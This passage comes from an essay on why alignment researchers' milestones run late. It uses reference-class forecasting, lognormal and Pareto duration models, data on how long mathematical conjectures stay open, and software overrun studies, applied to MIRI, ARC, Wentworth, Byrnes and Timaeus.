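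Even among the candidates in the analysis who finished, 28.5% of the women and 23.1% of the men had changed their supervisor, institute or thesis topic. Van de Schoot and colleagues list constant changes of topic among the warning signs of delay. MIRI and ARC changed their immediate research problems several times, so delays there would be unsurprising. Supervisors also usually steer students towards questions they can answer in a few years, whereas alignment researchers choose theirs because the answer would matter. If anything, alignment milestones should run later than doctorates.

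### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how the planner gathers a set of similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have applied a simpler version to a large sample of projects by comparing predicted costs with actual ones.

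Kahneman and Tversky also give a rule for how far to trust one's own impression. Suppose a researcher expects a milestone to take 6 months, and similar milestones took 18 months on average. The forecast should be 18 months if past impressions did not predict how long each piece of work took, 6 if they predicted it perfectly, and somewhere in between, perhaps 12, if they were moderately useful. MIRI's low correlation suggests that people working on agent foundations should keep their forecasts close to the average.

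The difficulty is deciding which average to use. Kahneman's expert could recall other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, and picture each at the same stage as his own. In a longer account from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the expert says he can't think of anything that sets his team favourably apart from the rest. The team had about as good a reference class as it could have hoped for, but it quietly dropped the forecast and carried on with the project.

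Wentworth had no such class in December 2021, when he set a date for his algorithms. His own previous six months on the problem were the closest match, but they were a single unfinished case, from which he could learn only that six months might not be enough. MIRI's work on agency was a larger class, but he had a reason to think his own work differed from it. Even if he had accepted the comparison, MIRI's cases would have supported very different estimates. Logical induction came little more than a year after Soares named his five problems, while MIRI gave up on its main 2017 project after nearly four years. Doctorates offer far more cases but resemble his work much less. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a publisher who must choose whether to compare a book with others by the same author or with books in general.

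The problem is worse for whole agendas, because none of the five is complete. Unfinished agendas can show that the work takes longer than the years spent so far, but not how much longer. Nobody knows how many steps remain, so nobody can say what stage an agenda has reached.

Individual milestones are more promising, because the eighteen estimates collected here form a crude reference class. Researchers met between 22% and 33% of their dates, depending on how strictly one counts, and dropped about a fifth of their milestones. Someone planning a new milestone could start from those figures. Most of the estimates come from one organisation, Timaeus, so the figures would suit a team building measuring tools better than a theorist working alone.

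## Whether research without an agreed framework slips in its own way

Research without an agreed framework probably slips in one way that routine work mostly avoids. A researcher can reach a milestone on time and then find that it didn't lead toward the goal. Such research also has unknown steps and very uneven durations, but so do software projects and pure mathematics. Those two features explain why some work runs years late and why the time remaining can grow, but not why researchers met only four of eighteen dates, because planners should meet half of their median dates however uncertain the work is.

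### When the milestone changes

In *The Plan*, Wentworth uses gliders to illustrate the problem. Engineers can keep extending a glider's range and measure every improvement, but they won't get to the Moon that way. He thinks alignment researchers don't yet understand their problem well enough to recognise a step in the right direction. If so, their milestones are guesses about what will matter, and some will be wrong.

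A researcher who discovers this halfway through should stop, and calling the abandoned milestone late would be misleading. This is partly true of ARC's successive goals. But the defence applies to few of the dated estimates. Researchers missed fourteen dates and dropped only four of the milestones, one of which was Byrnes's journal paper, a writing task. Goals without dates changed more often, so the defence applies mainly to unscheduled work.

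Replacing a milestone with another that serves the same purpose can also hide a delay. After their image editor failed, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, they hoped eventually to build a simulator that would make today's simulators obsolete, but the project had produced nothing notable by the end of the year. The editor and the simulator were both meant to provide feedback on the theory from a working product. If a plan post states the purpose of each milestone, readers can apply the original date to whatever replaces it.

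Research can also finish early without advancing the work it was meant to support, and this is harder to detect. MIRI developed logical induction earlier than expected, but the result did little for its work on AI that accepts correction, which had seemed to depend on it. A count of met and missed dates would still record logical induction as a success. An engineer building a satellite's fuel tank knows that the satellite needs one, but MIRI could not be as sure that its work on correction needed logical induction.

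### When nobody can list the steps

Suppose a planner lists five steps of a year each and expects to need five years. Half the time, finishing a step reveals another one, and the new steps behave in the same way. Each original step then becomes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 steps, including itself, so the work takes ten years on average. After four years, an average of three steps are left on the list, instead of the one the planner expected. If every finished step revealed one new step, the list would never get shorter.

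Alignment theory seems to be like this. Byrnes's detour into social status was an unlisted step of this kind.

But the planner doesn't need to know what the new steps will be. After two or three years, he has some idea of how often finishing one step reveals another, and he can lengthen his estimate accordingly. Counting only the steps he can see is easier to excuse in his first estimate than in his third, when he is making the ordinary mistake of ignoring his own record.

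Erik Bernhardsson, a software developer, makes this sort of allowance by feel. In *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), he compares adding up estimates for each part of a project with going by how nervous he feels about unexpected risks. He finds the second method far more accurate for anything longer than a few weeks, though his only evidence is his own experience.

### How sound estimates produce long delays

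Even a planner who knows every step can finish very late if the durations vary widely. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If σ is the spread (standard deviation) of that curve,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

With a spread of 1, the mean is e^0.5, or 1.65, times the median. About two-thirds of projects take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, and about one in seven takes more than three times the median. The mean is higher than the median because a project can overrun by any amount but can't take less than zero time.

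Bernhardsson checked the idea against a set of software estimates. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean ratio was 1.81. The developers were as likely to finish early as late, but the late projects overran by so much that the work overall took far longer than planned.

The trouble gets worse when a planner adds up several stages, because means add and medians don't. Take five independent stages in a row, each with a median of one year and a spread of 1. The mean total is 5 × 1.65 = 8.24 years. There is no simple exact formula for the median total, but a standard approximation treats the total as lognormal, with the same mean and variance as the true sum. Each stage has a variance of e(e − 1), or about 4.67, so the total has a variance of about 23.4, and

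median total ≈ 8.24 / √(1 + 23.4/8.24²) ≈ 7.1 years.

For three stages, the same approximation gives 3.94 years, and Bernhardsson's figure is 3.98, so it is accurate enough here.

A planner who adds the five medians and promises the result in five years has only about a one-in-four chance of meeting that date. Alignment researchers met 22% of their dates. Many of their milestones involve several stages, so adding up the estimates for each stage could explain much of this record, even if the researchers weren't too optimistic about any single stage. This arithmetic mistake leads to a larger underestimate when the work is less predictable. If the five stages had a spread of 0.5, the median total would be only 5.5 years.

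Using the most likely duration as the estimate, instead of the median, has a similar effect. If durations are lognormal, the chance of finishing by the most likely time is 31% when the standard deviation of the log duration is 0.5, and 16% when it is 1. Researchers in an unpredictable field could therefore miss more dates than engineers do without being any more optimistic.

### Why the time remaining may not shrink

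Imagine a researcher who tries about one idea a month. Each has a 2% chance of working, and the failures teach him nothing. The time to success then roughly follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of being unfinished at time t is e^(−kt), where k is the rate of success. For a project that is still unfinished at t, the median time remaining, r, is the value that satisfies

e^(−k(t + r)) / e^(−kt) = e^(−kr) = 1/2, so r = (ln 2)/k.

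The time already spent cancels out. With k at 0.02 a month, the median remaining time is about 35 months at the start and still about 35 months after three years of failure.

In a Pareto distribution, very long durations are more common and the time remaining grows. The chance of being unfinished at time t is (t₀/t)^a, where t₀ is the shortest possible duration and a smaller exponent a means more very long projects. For a project unfinished at t,

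(t / (t + r))^a = 1/2, so t + r = t × 2^(1/a), and r = t(2^(1/a) − 1).

When a = 1, this gives r = t. Suppose an agenda of this kind began in January 2020. In January 2023, its median finishing date is January 2026. If it is still unfinished then, the new median date is January 2032. When a = 2, the median time remaining is about 0.41 times the time spent, so the same agenda would have about 15 months left after three years and about 30 months left after six.

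In *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, Cook applies the Pareto model to late projects and concludes that "the finish line is moving away from you." He adds that the calculation assumes you know only how long the project has taken. Anyone who knows that particular pieces are complete should use that information too.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives an explanation of the pattern that suits alignment research well. It shows that the estimated time remaining can grow even if the rate of success never changes, as long as nobody knows the rate. Suppose a researcher thinks every rate between zero and one success a year is equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over those rates gives a chance of (1 − e^(−t))/t that the work is unfinished after t years. The median time remaining is 1.6 years at the start and 5.1 years after five years without success. It grows because the lack of success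 is evidence that the problem is probably one of the hard ones.

The growth eventually stops if the researcher can rule out very low rates, which an agreed framework should make easier. People in a mature field have seen many similar problems and know roughly how long the slow ones take. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* similarly argues against forecasting how long something will last from its age alone, because most things have a characteristic time scale that the forecast should include. Nobody knows the time scale for an alignment agenda, so its horizon may reasonably keep growing for longer than an engineering project's would.

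### Telling bias from wide uncertainty

A rolling horizon in an unfinished project is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Suppose 80 projects follow the Pareto model with a = 1, and all of them are unfinished after a year. Each planner correctly forecasts a median of one more year. By the end of year 2, 40 projects have finished, and the planners of the other 40 forecast a median of two more years. Twenty of those projects finish by the end of year 4, and the remaining planners forecast a median of four more years. At the end of year 8, ten projects are left. Their planners have missed three dates in a row and now forecast a median of eight more years, even though half of the projects in each round finished by their forecast date.

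Anyone who looked only at those ten would conclude that the planners were far too optimistic. All five alignment agendas are unfinished, so it would be easy to make the same mistake about them. Wentworth's apparent estimate of the time remaining at least doubled between 2022 and 2024, but that could happen to a well-calibrated researcher working on a hard problem.

A fair test has to include every project the planners started. Planners whose first dates are medians should meet about half of them, however uncertain they are. The alignment researchers met far fewer, so they did badly if their dates were medians.

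Revisions should also be unpredictable. Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance of finishing by the end of 2028. By next year, good news might raise that to 80% or bad news lower it to 40%. If 60% is the right figure today, the two are equally likely. If a colleague can tell that bad news is much more likely, the researcher should lower the figure now. This works only if the date stays fixed, because when a median date passes with the work unfinished, the new median is always later.

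An article in Communications of the ACM describes software estimates that fail this test. People who admit that a project has already taken longer than expected still predict that it will finish sooner than it does. If that happens regularly, the next revision is predictable. The alignment posts offer almost no revisions to check, because their authors rarely give a second probability for the same event. Wentworth did lower his odds for the whole plan from above 50% to below it, but a single revision is weak evidence.

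Forecasts can appear calibrated and still be useless. Ord gives the example of predicting every year that each person will live as long again as they already have. Over whole lifetimes, half of those estimates are too high and half too low, even though the rule gives a 90-year-old another 90 years. MIRI's yearly scores, which were right only on average, have a milder form of this weakness.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

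Mathematical conjectures are a way to study the effect of unknown steps separately from that of changing milestones. Mathematicians agree on what a conjecture claims and what would count as a proof, so the milestone doesn't change, but nobody knows the steps in advance. If an agreed framework made research time predictable, mathematicians should be able to predict how long a conjecture will take to prove.

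Alignment researchers' yearly plans don't underestimate how long the work takes. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists when mathematicians posed and proved several famous conjectures. The Adams conjecture took 8 years to prove, the last of the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

A list of proved conjectures makes mathematics look faster than it is, because it leaves out the ones still open. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, counts both in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* and estimates that half of notable conjectures are still open after about 100 years. The share still open falls roughly exponentially, so a conjecture that has been open for a century would have about another century to go.

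The choice of data also affected a forecast about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010, a *New Scientist* article used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle it by 2024. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) used 144 conjectures, 84 of them open, and put the chance at 41%. Nobody had settled it by 2024, which is consistent with both forecasts.

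Hisano and Sornette's simplest model, an exponential, gives each conjecture a 1% chance of resolution per year, which implies a median of 69 years. A lognormal model with a median of about 67 years and a log standard deviation of 1.2 fits about as well, but its predictions differ for old conjectures. For a conjecture that has been open for 100 years, the exponential model still gives a median of 69 more years, while the lognormal model gives about 97. Data on 144 conjectures over several centuries are not enough to determine whether the time remaining stays constant or grows, so data on five unfinished alignment agendas are not enough either.

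The spread is more informative about alignment than the typical length. Famous conjectures are often famous because they resisted proof, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that their data leave out many that took only years or a few decades. Most alignment theorems should take far less than a century. Bergal suggests the comparison only for theoretical AI problems that resemble mathematical ones. Kosoy's regret bounds fit that description better than a search for the right definition of an agent does.

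The time past work took may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model made ten mathematical advances announced in August 2026, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models are dramatically changing mathematical research. If they also speed up alignment theory, estimates based on past durations will be too long, at least for problems that researchers can state precisely.

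### Whether the difference is one of degree

The best case against treating alignment as special is that software projects also run late, even though their teams work with established tools and usually know that a solution exists. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, cites an industry report in which only 20% of software projects finished on time by their original plan, about the same as the alignment researchers' 22%. In Little's own sample of 106 projects from one company, the work took on average twice as long as estimated, and the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution.

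Very large overruns are also common enough in software to need a Pareto-like model. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual and estimated costs for 4,677 projects. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean 1.8, almost the same as in Bernhardsson's data on time. Ratios above 2 followed a power law equivalent to a Pareto exponent of 1.3. By the formula for r, a project that has spent four times its budget will typically spend another 2.8 times its budget before it is finished. Schedule overruns also followed a power law, in the smaller set of projects with schedule data.

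They think the cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part can set off a chain of faults in others. Soares made a similar point about confusions that depend on other confusions. Their sample also left out projects that organisations had cancelled, so the true figures are probably worse.

These figures weaken one explanation of the alignment record. The organisations usually called their estimates the "most likely" cost, but about half of the projects cost no more than that. People who say "most likely" may be giving something close to a median, at least for costs.

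Engineers also discover steps they hadn't planned. In slides for a cost-estimating workshop, Galorath (2018) describes a project in which engineers found a serious technical problem early and had to change the design. The team's uncertainty grew as it discovered such risks, peaked around the critical design review, and shrank as the project neared completion.

None of the alignment agendas has clearly reached the stage where uncertainty shrinks. Byrnes ended 2025 with more doubts about his two main approaches than he began with, and Wentworth and Lorell described their work as more exploratory than before. A design review works because engineers already agree on what a complete design must contain.

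Alignment research therefore resembles software development in its unknown steps and uneven durations, differing in degree at most. The comparison is weaker for milestones that turn out not to matter. Software customers change their minds too, but a team can show them a prototype and find out within weeks. Nobody can test a theory of alignment on the kind of AI that Byrnes or Wentworth has in mind, because that AI doesn't exist yet, so alignment researchers may pursue a mistaken milestone for years, as MIRI perhaps did.

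### Planning when the steps are unknown

Researchers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can address it early. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) advises them to begin with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time. Many people begin with the easy parts, make visible progress, then find that a hard part can't be done, so the whole approach fails and the earlier work is wasted.

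One of his methods ranks tasks by how quickly they are likely to fail. If a task takes time T, has a probability p of succeeding and could fail at any moment, its failure rate λ satisfies p = e^(−λT), so

λ = ln(1/p) / T.

Steinhardt compares a 12-hour calculation that has a 90% chance of working with a 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Their failure rates are about 0.009 and 0.22 per hour, so the shorter, riskier task should come first. His other method gives the same answer. Starting with the risky task has a 35% chance of avoiding 12 wasted hours, an average saving of 4.2 hours, while starting with the calculation saves an average of 0.2 hours.

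The evidence that this works is mostly Steinhardt's own experience. He made little progress for over a year, then finished a project about every four months after changing his approach, though he says other changes also helped.

A quick test is useful only if the researcher learns something when it fails. Steinhardt warns that one failed experiment may rule out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he tries to find out why it failed and whether related ideas would fail for the same reason. Wentworth and Lorell's image editor was a quick early test, but its failure taught them little. ARC's habit of looking for a plausible way an algorithm could fail is closer to Steinhardt's advice, because one good counterexample can eliminate a whole family of approaches.

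His method also needs a list of tasks and a rough probability for each, which researchers lack when they can't see the remaining steps. They can still apply it to the steps they do see. They can say when they expect to know whether the riskiest part of a theory works, instead of promising the finished theory by a certain date. Either a positive or a negative answer would meet that date. Timaeus made this kind of promise in 2023, when it said it would reach a verdict on whether its approach was viable.
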